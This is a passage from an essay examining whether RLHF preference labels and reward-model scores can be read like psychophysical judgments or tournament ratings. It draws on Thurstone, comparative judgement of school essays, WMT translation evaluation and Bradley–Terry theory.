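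In the summarisation tasks, labellers judged something closer to overall quality. A good summary was useful, accurate and understandable on its own. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This was a success if the goal was to satisfy labellers, but Ziegler and colleagues called it worrisome because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

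They suspected that labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did help with accuracy, and 26 of the 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of the 30 news summaries that the researchers checked made only supported statements. But they had hoped for a different kind of summary, and concluded that the labellers had not been judging by "the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn".

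The same paper says that the questions had no "unambiguous ground truth". Two of the researchers picked the same passage out of four only about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a hired labeller agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Labellers could still be held to a standard, because a standard can be vague in close cases and still rule out some answers. The standard was the researchers' own, and labellers could fail to meet it even when they agreed with each other.

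### Training the judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their goal was summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and that they hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. This is a clear example of the role Coyne calls extension.

The instructions listed six considerations, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They included no fixed rule for trading one against another, and labellers were expected to learn this from practice and feedback. During training, labellers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers later held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the lowest-performing workers. A company would have had no reason to train and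 select labellers this way if it wanted to know which summaries people liked.

Labellers also used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better. That wording suits a question with a right answer rather than a matter of taste, because someone can strongly prefer tea without being confident that tea is better.

Stiennon and colleagues measured each labeller's "accuracy" by comparing the labeller's choices with the researchers' own. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is about the same given the margins of error. On another set, using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if labellers made partly independent mistakes.

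This is a weaker check than weighing an object, as psychophysicists could, because it compares one person's judgment with another's. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, or they may just have compromised.

The paper refers to "human preferences" throughout, but also describes checks that they "reflect a real quality difference". It traces its approach to research on ranking search results, some of which used people's clicks as data. It cites none of the three sources in the 2017 passage.

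Where people might disagree about how a model ought to behave, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the affected groups to help define good behaviour and to work as labellers. Labellers would then have authority over the standard, instead of just applying one that researchers had chosen.

### From summaries to assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, assistants that had to handle many more kinds of request than a summariser. The paper describes its training material as "human preference data" and reports that the models also suited the preferences of "held-out" labellers, who had produced none of that data. So the models had learned a standard that labellers shared, but people may share a standard because they recognise the same quality, have similar tastes or follow similar instructions.

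OpenAI published its labelling instructions for the project. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says they contained pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthfulness is usually a matter of fact, but helpfulness depends on what the user needs, and judgments of harm often depend on values as well as facts. If a labeller chooses a cautious answer over a more useful one, the resulting score combines all these considerations, and the record doesn't show which of them decided the choice.

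Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the term "preference model" for the network that scores responses. It also estimated Elo scores for whole language models from crowdworkers' choices between them. This applied chess ratings directly, whereas the 2017 paper had only compared its rewards to them.

When a worker was unsure which response was better, Anthropic discarded the comparison. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 are unsure. Dropping the unsure workers gives A 75% of the choices and a lead of 1.10. Counting each of them as half a vote for each response gives A 65% and a lead of 0.62. Christiano and colleagues had split ties this way, and left out only the pairs that a person couldn't compare. If the 40 workers were indifferent, a measure of taste should include them, because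 indifference is part of their taste. There is a better case for leaving them out if they lacked the knowledge to judge.

Anthropic's labellers could also show how strongly they favoured a response on an eight-point scale, but training used only the direction of the choice. Meta tried to keep the extra information in its Llama 2 models. Lambert gives the modified loss as

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

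where m is larger when the chosen response is much better. If a labeller rates two responses 5 and 2, m can be 3, and the model has to put the chosen response 3 points ahead to get the loss that a tie would normally give. The gap then no longer equals the log-odds of a choice, so the score is not strictly a Bradley–Terry score. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk.

### A true reward for preferences

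*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The derivation starts from ordinary RLHF, which rewards high-scoring responses but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r / β)

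Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. The difference then depends only on probabilities that the language model can calculate. With β at 0.1, predicting that 75% of labellers will choose A over B requires the odds of writing A instead of B to rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes in each can produce a factor this large.

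The paper calls r the "ground-truth reward" and the formula a "preference model". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) combines the two ideas, defining r as the "latent true reward function representing human preferences". Statisticians use "true" for any unknown quantity they want to estimate, as Thurstone did when he wrote of a "true" difference between two crimes, so the word need not mean that some responses are objectively better.

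Other descriptions are harder to reconcile. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), labellers decide which response is "more accurate or preferable". If an accurate answer is less pleasant to read than an inaccurate one, the labeller has to know whether to judge accuracy or preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) keeps the older word "strength" and defines reward as its logarithm. This only changes Bradley–Terry from its ratio form to its logistic form, but the word "reward" makes a tendency to win sound like something worth pursuing.

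### Strength and utility in the classroom

Current teaching is no more consistent. Lambert's book introduces Bradley–Terry by saying that items have a latent strength and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of it. It sums up the reward model's task with the question "How good is this whole answer?" Yet the chapter on preferences uses two poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example of a choice with no right answer. Lambert also notes that the chosen response may be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

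The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an economic result from the 1940s, shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person acts as if maximising its average value. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two options and that the preferences never run in a circle. In his lecture, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the axioms hold. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and involve several qualities that one number can't fully represent.

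The criticism applies more to how the scores are used than to how they are estimated. Anyone can fit Bradley–Terry to a set of choices without assuming the theorem, and Christiano and colleagues did not cite it. But reinforcement learning then maximises the average score, which requires stronger assumptions. Suppose one language model's responses always score 2, while another's score 0 half the time and 5 half the time. Training favours the second model because its average is 2.5. However, labellers compared individual responses, and nobody asked them whether a chance of the better response was worth the risk of the worse one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing of utilities from choices between gambles like this, whereas the spacing of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how consistently judges choose. The 5 may therefore only mean that nearly everyone slightly preferred that response.

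*Human Preference Models*, Koyejo's slides for a Stanford course, teaches the economic account much more directly. The slides present language models alongside applications such as buying cars and choosing routes, derive Bradley–Terry from random utility, and equate "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning. In one exercise, students design a choice model to evaluate the "quality" of a language model and decide whom to ask.

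Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* simulates 200 comparisons among 50 responses with known "true" utilities, with noisy labels on 10% of the comparisons. Several methods recover scores that correlate with the true ones. This is a fair test of the methods, but it assumes that everybody has the same utilities and that contrary labels are noise. The term "utility" comes from economics, but the simulation treats disagreement more like a psychophysics experimenter who already knows how much each object weighs.

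### What comparisons are for now

Developers now check many answers automatically, so comparisons have a narrower role than they did in 2022. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, developers use them mainly to teach style and other qualities that are hard to specify. A larger share of comparisons therefore involves questions on which people may reasonably differ.

Some reward models no longer use comparisons. An outcome reward model learns from individual answers labelled correct or incorrect, and a process reward model learns from labels on each step of the reasoning. Their scores are much easier to interpret as measures of quality, because a wrong solution to an equation is wrong even if people prefer it. Developers also use rubrics, which are written criteria for a particular prompt, and usually have another AI model judge answers against them. A rubric makes the standard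 easier to inspect, although somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

Pairwise training can also teach a reward model to score correctness. Developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train a Bradley–Terry model to score the correct one higher. In a similar example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase. A program can check for capital letters and label the response that followed the instruction as "preferred", so no person has to choose between them. The training loss is the same as for the goldfish poems.

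Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The founding papers on summarisation printed their instructions to labellers, so readers can tell that labellers were asked to choose the better summary rather than their own favourite. For most current models, outsiders know only that the data are called "preferences" and can't tell which of these labellers were asked to choose.

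## Can labellers be treated like observers in a perception experiment?

A labeller who picks the better of two summaries is doing nearly the same task as the judges who compared handwriting specimens for early psychologists, so this is where labelling should most resemble a perception experiment. Much of the evidence comes from schools, where researchers have tested comparison as a replacement for marking. Their judges often agreed closely about which texts were better, though this is weaker evidence than it seems.

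### School essays

In the 1910s, the American educators Edward Thorndike and Milo Hillegas built scales from schoolwork, Thorndike for handwriting and Hillegas for English composition. They had judges compare specimens, then spaced the specimens by how often judges preferred one to another. A teacher could grade a pupil's work by finding the specimen closest to it in quality. Thurstone pointed out that Thorndike's procedure relied on Case V of the law of comparative judgment, which assumes equal dispersions, although Thorndike had not set out the theory.

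Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, suggested in 2004 that examiners could stop awarding marks and instead decide which of two scripts was better. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), he describes the technique as "borrowed from psychophysics". A harsh examiner and a lenient one may give the same essay different marks but still agree that it is better than another. Supporters also argue, following the psychologist Donald Laming, that people make every judgment by comparing one thing with another, so examiners may as well compare two real essays.

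Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays about managing river floods. Twenty-three teachers and examiners read pairs of essays on a screen. They had official statements of what matters in geography, but no mark scheme. In the early rounds, the software paired essays that had won equally often, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It then estimated a score for each essay and paired essays with similar scores, because comparing an excellent essay with a very poor one gives little information. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of the possible pairs, so each essay appeared in about 12 of them.

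Researchers usually report the precision of such a scale as its scale separation reliability:

(variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

A perfectly precise scale would have a reliability of 1. The geography scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Squaring these gives 24.6 and 0.66, so the reliability was (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6 = 0.97. When two people marked a similar question in the ordinary way, their marks correlated at only 0.59. Pollitt had found a reliability of 0.96 in a pilot with 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged 9 to 11.

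### The dispute over reliability

These figures were too high. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* attributes the problem to the way the software chose pairs, and credits its discovery to a 2015 report by Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment. If all the essays were equally good and the judges tossed coins, about an eighth of the essays would win all of the first three rounds and another eighth would lose all three. If the software then compared winners mostly with winners and losers with losers, the two groups would seldom meet, so later results would do little to reduce the chance difference between their scores. The formula would then count this difference as a real one between essays.

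The geography scores look too spread out. Taken literally, they imply that judges would choose the better of two essays one standard deviation apart more than 99% of the time. That is hard to believe when markers found it so difficult to agree on the essays.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) tests adaptive against random pairing on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One team of experienced markers compared pairs chosen by an adaptive algorithm, and another team compared random pairs. Each essay received about 14 judgments from the first team and 13 from the second. The reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. When judges then compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84. The scores from random pairs also predicted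 pupils' results in other English assessments slightly better, so much of the gain in reliability from adaptive pairing was probably not real.

Even without adaptive pairing, comparative judgement can be quite reliable. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) found that a text needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, 2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Researchers can also test reliability by dividing the judges into two random groups, fitting separate scores to each group's comparisons and correlating the results. This test is more transparent, but it understates the reliability of the full set because each group has only half the data.

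### Agreement with ordinary marks

The geography scores correlated with the original marks at only 0.63, perhaps because the judges were looking for something different. Their comments often mentioned the "strength" of a candidate's argument, a word that does not appear in the mark scheme. But unreliable marks would also lower the correlation. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) list correlations from other studies ranging from 0.54 for English literature scripts to 0.91–0.95 for biology scripts, which examiners mark much more consistently. In their own trial with history answers, comparing pairs, ranking whole sets and ordinary marking all produced very similar orders.

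In the GCSE trial, 17 other examiners had marked every essay. The scores from random pairs correlated at 0.80 with the average of those marks. If that average were perfectly reliable and both methods measured the same thing, the expected correlation would be 0.85, the square root of the paired scores' reliability of 0.72. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded nearly the same qualities as the markers.

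Benton and Gallacher then asked whether comparing essays had any advantage in itself. For each random pair, they took one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, settling ties at random. They fitted the same kind of model to these results, and its scores predicted pupils' other results about as well as the scores from real comparisons. Comparison had done better than a single mark because it combined many judgments of each essay in a statistical model, and putting two essays side by side added nothing detectable. Comparison took about as much examiner time as marking every essay three times, but predicted other results only as well as marking it twice.

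This is some evidence against the claim that people are naturally better at comparing than at scoring. It comes from one study of one type of essay, but Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022) reports a similar result from four more studies. In those studies, comparisons that researchers derived from marks predicted other results better than direct comparisons did.

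### Machine translation

Machine translation researchers switched from scoring to comparing and then back again. WMT, originally the Workshop on Machine Translation, has held an annual competition between translation systems since 2006. At first, annotators scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency (how natural it sounded) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept). In 2007, two annotators gave the same score only about 40% of the time, and they seemed to have trouble telling fluency and adequacy apart. When annotators ranked several translations of the same sentence instead, they agreed on about 58% of pairs. Some of the improvement came from having only three answers to choose from (better, worse or tied), but agreement was higher even after allowing for chance. The organisers dropped the two scales the following year.

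From 2014, WMT turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating model that Microsoft developed to match players of online games. Like Elo's original system, it assumes that performances are normally distributed, but it also allows for a draw when two performances are close. WMT treated each translation system as a player and each comparison of two translations as a game.

In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment alongside ranking. In direct assessment, an annotator sees one machine translation next to a human reference translation and rates how well the machine translation conveys the meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. The two methods put the systems in very similar orders, and direct assessment became the official method in 2017. Under ranking, agreement had remained disappointing, the number of possible pairs grew rapidly as more systems entered, and the results could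 not show whether the best system was any good. Direct scores also made careless workers easier to identify, because the organisers could slip in damaged translations and check whether the scores fell.

The usual objection to scores is that some people are harsher than others. WMT dealt with this by rescaling each annotator's scores to the same average and spread. A similar adjustment to the marks in the GCSE study removed almost half the advantage that random comparisons had over single marking.

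### Is there a single attribute?

Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the judges were comparing, which could be any quality, such as weight or excellence, as long as people could say which specimen had more of it. Some text comparisons come close to meeting this requirement. The judges in Pollitt's pilot decided which of two pieces better fulfilled the purpose of its genre, either persuasion or storytelling. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut (2025) had 27 judges compare texts that Austrian pupils had written in English. The judges chose the better text overall and, in separate sessions, compared only task achievement, coherence, grammar or vocabulary. Questionnaires and recordings of eight judges thinking aloud suggested that the judges attended to relevant features under both kinds of instruction.

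But naming an attribute does not ensure that judges can isolate it. *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) describes tests of whether comparisons of open-ended mathematics answers measured mathematics or writing. Numeracy predicted the comparative scores of both primary and secondary pupils, but skill in written communication predicted only those of primary pupils. The younger pupils' scores seem to have partly measured how well they could write.

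Instructions for comparing language model responses are often much broader. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) say that open-ended text should be coherent, fluent, creative and engaging. They find these qualities hard to define, so they aim instead for text that resembles human writing. A developer who asks for the "better" response leaves labellers to decide how to weigh all these qualities.

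In Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants, labellers judged the two attributes separately. A model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which response was less harmful, and the reverse was also true. The more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. A model trained on both kinds of comparison could still predict both reasonably well, presumably by using the prompt to determine which attribute mattered. Such a reward model is useful, but it departs from Thurstone's idea of a single continuum, because a high score can mean helpfulness on one prompt and a polite refusal on another.

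### How many judgments does a pair receive?

Thurstone needed a proportion for every pair, and his 266 students provided 266 judgments of each. A pair of language model responses typically gets only one judgment, so the observed proportion is either 0% or 100%, which Thurstone's equation turns into an infinite distance.

Judges in the geography trial never saw most of the possible pairs either, but each essay appeared about 12 times, whereas a response in a preference dataset may appear only once. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. But those 36 results come from one person on one occasion, so they provide much less information than 36 independent judgments. Assessment researchers have the same problem when they convert rankings into pairs, and Holmes and colleagues note that this inflates reliability.

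Psychologists can have observers judge the same specimen repeatedly, but a reward model has to pool judgments of different responses that share features. If labellers repeatedly choose answers that give a worked example, the model can learn to score such answers highly, even though nobody has judged any single answer twice.

Developers could still run a version of the split-group test by training two reward models on comparisons from separate groups of labellers and correlating their scores on new responses. But if both reward models started from the same language model, a high correlation might be partly due to that shared starting point.

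### Do labellers repeat their own verdicts?

In WMT's 2007 trial, annotators who judged the same pair of translations twice gave the same verdict about 75% of the time, and different annotators agreed with each other about 58% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a more recent case of inconsistent labelling.

Thurstone's method infers distances from inconsistency in judgments, so some inconsistency is necessary. But when he applied his law to groups, he treated one judgment from each of many people like many judgments from one person. If all the annotators' impressions came from the same distribution, two annotators would agree about as often as one annotator agreed with themselves. The gap between 58% agreement with each other and 75% agreement with themselves suggests that part of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators.

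In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 18 people compare pairs of wireframe models of buildings, most of whom judged about 3,500 pairs. The correct model appeared on the screen, and they chose the wireframe that matched it more closely. They picked the less damaged model in 98.3% of the easy test pairs and repeated their own choices 89.4% of the time, but they agreed with one another only about 80% of the time.

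The annotators fell into two groups, one giving more weight to the corners of a building and the other to its edges. The split did not seem to depend on their professions. Thurstone made an exception for almost exactly this case, in which groups are "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. Agreement within each group was about 85%. When Langerman and colleagues left out every verdict of "equal", agreement rose to 90% and the groups disappeared, so the annotators may have differed partly over when to call a tie. Even so, if people can divide over a wireframe with the correct answer on the screen, labellers seem at least as likely to divide over the tone or length of a response.

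The statistical model can fit well even when judges disagree, although Whitehouse and Pollitt thought it would fail if judges disagreed about what made an essay good. Borg's students disagreed in stable ways about crimes, yet their pooled judgments fitted the model very well. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* also reports that the usual reliability figure can be too high when judges use different standards. Examiners can look for individual judges who often contradict the rest, and Whitehouse and Pollitt found four among their 23. But this check is better at finding one unusual judge than two large groups, because in an evenly divided panel the consensus lies between the groups and neither stands out.

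### Are the dispersions similar?

Some texts leave much more room for disagreement than others. The judges' decisions were unusually inconsistent for twenty of the geography essays. Labellers' impressions of a language model's joke probably vary more than their impressions of its correct conversion from miles to kilometres.

Unequal dispersions can distort the fitted scores considerably. Suppose A's average impression is 1 unit above B's. If both have a dispersion of 0.5, A wins 92% of comparisons by Thurstone's formula, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.46. If B's dispersion is 2 instead, A wins only 69% and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.78. The average impressions are still 1 unit apart, but the reward model would give a language model much less incentive to produce A instead of B.

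Even when he assumed r was zero, Thurstone needed at least four specimens to estimate each one's dispersion. A prompt with two responses gives only one proportion, however many labellers judge the pair.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Probabilistic reward models try to restore the missing dispersion by predicting a range of possible scores for each response. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a probability to each of several whole-number ratings. The chance that A beats B is then

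P(A beats B) = Σ P(A's rating is s) × P(B's rating is below s)

where the sum runs over every rating s. Suppose that A always gets a 3, while B gets a 1 or a 5 with equal probability. Both average 3, and each wins half of their comparisons. A third response, C, that always gets a 4 will beat A every time but beat B only half the time. Bradley–Terry cannot represent this pattern. It has to give A and B the same score because they tie, so C must have the same chance against both.

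Unlike Thurstone's normal curve, the distribution can also have two peaks, one for labellers who like a response and another for those who don't. But it still treats the two ratings in a pair as independent, which is Thurstone's assumption that r is zero.

The method doesn't restore the evidence from which Thurstone estimated his dispersions. Suppose response A beats response B 75% of the time. A might always get a 3 while B gets a 2 three times in four and a 4 otherwise, or B might always get a 3 while A gets a 4 three times in four and a 2 otherwise. Both versions fit the result perfectly, but the ambiguous response is B in the first and A in the second. Comparisons with other responses could show which version is right, if there were enough of them.

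Having one label per pair makes this worse. The paper shows that training pushes the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. A network that could memorise its training data would therefore rate every response in it with certainty, however much the labellers had hesitated. The spread that remains when the network scores a new response depends partly on how well it can predict labellers' choices. The paper calls this spread a measure of the model's confidence, which differs from how much people's impressions vary. For example, a network can give a wide spread to an unusual response that every labeller would like.

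An optional further step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor parts of the rating scale to fixed levels, much as Thorndike's specimens did for handwriting. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without these labels and 73.9% with them. Both scores are higher than the 71.3% averaged by the best earlier reward model in the comparison. But such benchmarks mainly test whether a model picks the right response, so they are weak evidence that its predicted spreads match the spread of human impressions.

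### Reliable scores and actual quality

The school trials show that people's impressions of a text's quality can form a reliable scale, even without a mark scheme. With suitable labellers and enough judgments, the same should be possible for many kinds of language model response. But reliability only measures how closely the scores would match if similar judges repeated the work, so scores can be reliable even when the judges share a bias.

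Suppose an essay's score is the sum of its real quality, a shared liking for neat presentation, and noise. Quality and neatness are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, while the noise has a variance of 0.2. The reliability is 2 / 2.2, or 0.91, which would look excellent, but the scores' correlation with real quality is only 1 / √2.2, or 0.67. Collecting ten times as many judgments would raise the reliability to 0.99 but the correlation with quality only to 0.70.

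Some supporters of comparative judgement have replied that a good essay is one that experts collectively prefer, so experts' scores must be valid. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs criticised this argument in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, and Jones and Inglis largely agree. One problem is that researchers often remove judges who disagree with the rest, which is hard to justify if the experts' collective view defines quality. Developers who drop labellers for disagreeing with the majority face the same problem, unless they have independent reasons to think the majority is right.

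Jones and Inglis looked for outside evidence instead, comparing the judgments of research mathematicians with those of postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16. The postgraduates' judgments were unreliable, and their scores correlated only modestly with the mathematicians'. The low reliability was a sign that the postgraduates lacked the necessary knowledge. If they had all relied on the same superficial feature, such as the length of a proof, their judgments would have been reliable and this sign would have been missing.

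In machine translation, experts later contradicted well-supported scores. WMT's direct scores averaged many judgments, and the organisers checked for careless workers. In 2021, researchers at Google had professional translators mark each error in leading entries from the previous year's competition, with the full document visible. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones.

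## Can responses be treated like players in a tournament?

Researchers say that the preferred response in a pair "wins", and they report a language model's "win rate" as if it had played matches. If responses are like players, reward scores could deserve some of the trust we place in chess ratings, which predict the results of new games and agree with chess engines' evaluations of the moves. But a response differs from a chess player in several ways, and some of these differences weaken the comparison much more than others.

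### Who decides the winner

The result of a chess game doesn't depend on who is watching, and a player would notice if an arbiter recorded a win as a loss. A response, however, wins only because a labeller picks it, and labellers may not keep track of what they picked. In experiments on "choice blindness", a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators of preference data failed to detect such swaps, and that reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels with no visible change in the standard metrics.

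The outcome also depends on who judges. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Elo's chess players had good days and bad days, but a response contains the same words every time anyone reads it, so all the variation has to come from the judging. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) model this by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility, and that the annotator always picks the response with the larger total. The only randomness is in which annotator is drawn, and if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic curve across annotators, the choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula. Calling this quantity a "bias" presumes that utility measures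 the response's quality, whereas an economist would call the same quantity the annotator's taste.

### One game each

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that chess has far more games than players, whereas a preference dataset has about as many responses as comparisons. In later work, Sun and co-authors contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Its 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of about 26,000 per model.

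Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. If 40,000 pairs contain 80,000 different responses, scoring them all would take roughly 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Zermelo's method would fail on such data, because each pair is a separate tournament with an undefeated winner.

A reward model can score a response that has never been compared with another, because it computes the score from the text. Sports analysts similarly rate a new team from its line-up and budget before it has played. A chess federation that worked this way would rate newcomers by their coaches and study habits. Its ratings might be quite accurate, but anyone who copied the habits without learning to play would also get a higher rating.

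### What the convergence result guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that scoring unseen responses can work in principle. They represent each prompt and response by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and assume that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers. They also assume that comparisons with a nearly certain winner are rare. Given enough comparisons, a suitable neural network's predicted win probabilities approach the true ones, and its score gaps approach the true gaps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to

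n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, β measures how smooth the reward is and α measures how rare the lopsided comparisons are.

The bound shrinks very slowly when the embedding is long. With α = 1, β = 2 and an embedding of 100 numbers, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the bound takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many comparisons. Embeddings from language models usually contain thousands of numbers. Reward models learn faster than this, presumably because labellers' choices depend on far fewer features, but the theorem doesn't prove that explanation.

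The theorem also starts from the assumption that a true reward exists, so it provides no evidence for one.

The theory does support one habit of tournament organisers, pairing players of similar strength. The bound on the error in a score gap contains a factor of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is a win probability. This factor is 4 for an even match and about 101 when one response would win 99% of the time.

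### Getting only the order right

Depending on how its scores are used, a reward model may only need to put responses in the right order, without getting the gaps between scores right. If a developer generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any model that orders them correctly will pick the same one. Sun and colleagues call correct ordering "order consistency" and argue that it is all a reward model needs. It is enough for picking the best response, but reinforcement learning maximises an average score, which depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

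They also prove that a model that matches noisy labels closely enough must put most pairs in the right order. If it fails to match a fraction δε of the labels, it orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of the pairs correctly, where κ allows for pairs that labellers find hard. This guarantee is weak, because even with the best choice of ε and δ, a model that matches 99% of the labels is guaranteed to order only 60% of pairs correctly. Real labels are too noisy for any model to match that many.

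The Bradley–Terry formula is optional if only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues' alternative ignores the pairing, labels each response a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the response's embedding. The classifier's score estimates how likely a response is to beat whatever response it is paired with, so ranking responses by this score is much like ranking chess players by the percentage of games they have won.

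They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and the researchers made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. Each trained reward model then chose the best of 500 responses, and the golden model scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better and were less affected by wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

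The simulated labellers made errors exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, with the chance of a correct label rising along the logistic curve as the gap in true scores grew. Bradley–Terry therefore usually performed worse even though it was the right model for these data. The experiment shows how efficiently each method learns a true score from noisy labels, but not whether human choices contain one, because the golden model supplied the score.

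### Chess, Go and poker

Sun compares scoring responses to different prompts with using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck matters more in poker than in chess, so a large difference in skill may produce only a small difference in win rate. In the same way, labellers may agree readily about two answers to an arithmetic problem and split over two poems. Sun suggests learning a second number for each response, V, for how hard it is to evaluate:

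P(A beats B) = σ((R(A) − R(B)) / √((V(A)² + V(B)²) / 2))

With a score gap of 1, A wins 73% of comparisons if both values of V are 1, and 62% if both are 2. V is the same quantity as Thurstone's discriminal dispersion, and it is just as hard to estimate from one judgment per pair.

V adjusts the unit of the scale for each game but does not fix the zero point. If nobody plays both chess and poker, no results can show whether a 2000-rated chess player is better at chess than a 2000-rated poker player is at poker. Sun and colleagues propose connecting the games by having labellers compare responses to different prompts.

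The argument for comparing responses to different prompts is statistical. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller's errors follow the standard logistic curve. About 67% of the labels will be correct. If the standard deviation is 2, about 78% will be, because the gaps between scores are wider and easier to see. Pairing responses from different prompts widens the gaps in the same way. In the simulations, these cross-prompt labels produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar.

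The golden model could compare a poem with an explanation of tax law because it gives every text a number. But if its developers trained it in the usual way, on pairs that share a prompt, the human data did not fix its zero point for each prompt. The simulated labels would then partly reflect arbitrary effects of its training. A person could judge whether the poem is better as a poem than the explanation is as an explanation, and that comparison makes some sense if the score measures quality. It makes less sense if the score measures taste, because the person who wanted help with tax had no use for a poem.

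### Do preferences run in circles?

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), some reward function can reproduce any set of majority choices that contains no such cycle. The paper also proves that if three or more labellers rank a large number of responses, their majority choices will almost certainly contain a cycle.

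This is less damaging than it sounds, because the cycles in the proof arise from having only a few labellers vote. The labellers rank responses according to Luce's model, and under that model the win rates in the wider population fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

Judging each pair only once can also produce cycles by chance. Three responses can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with A beating B 75% of the time, B beating C 60% and A beating C 82%, and someone who judges each pair once, with independent errors, will still give circular answers about 16% of the time. Tossing a coin for each pair would give circular answers 25% of the time.

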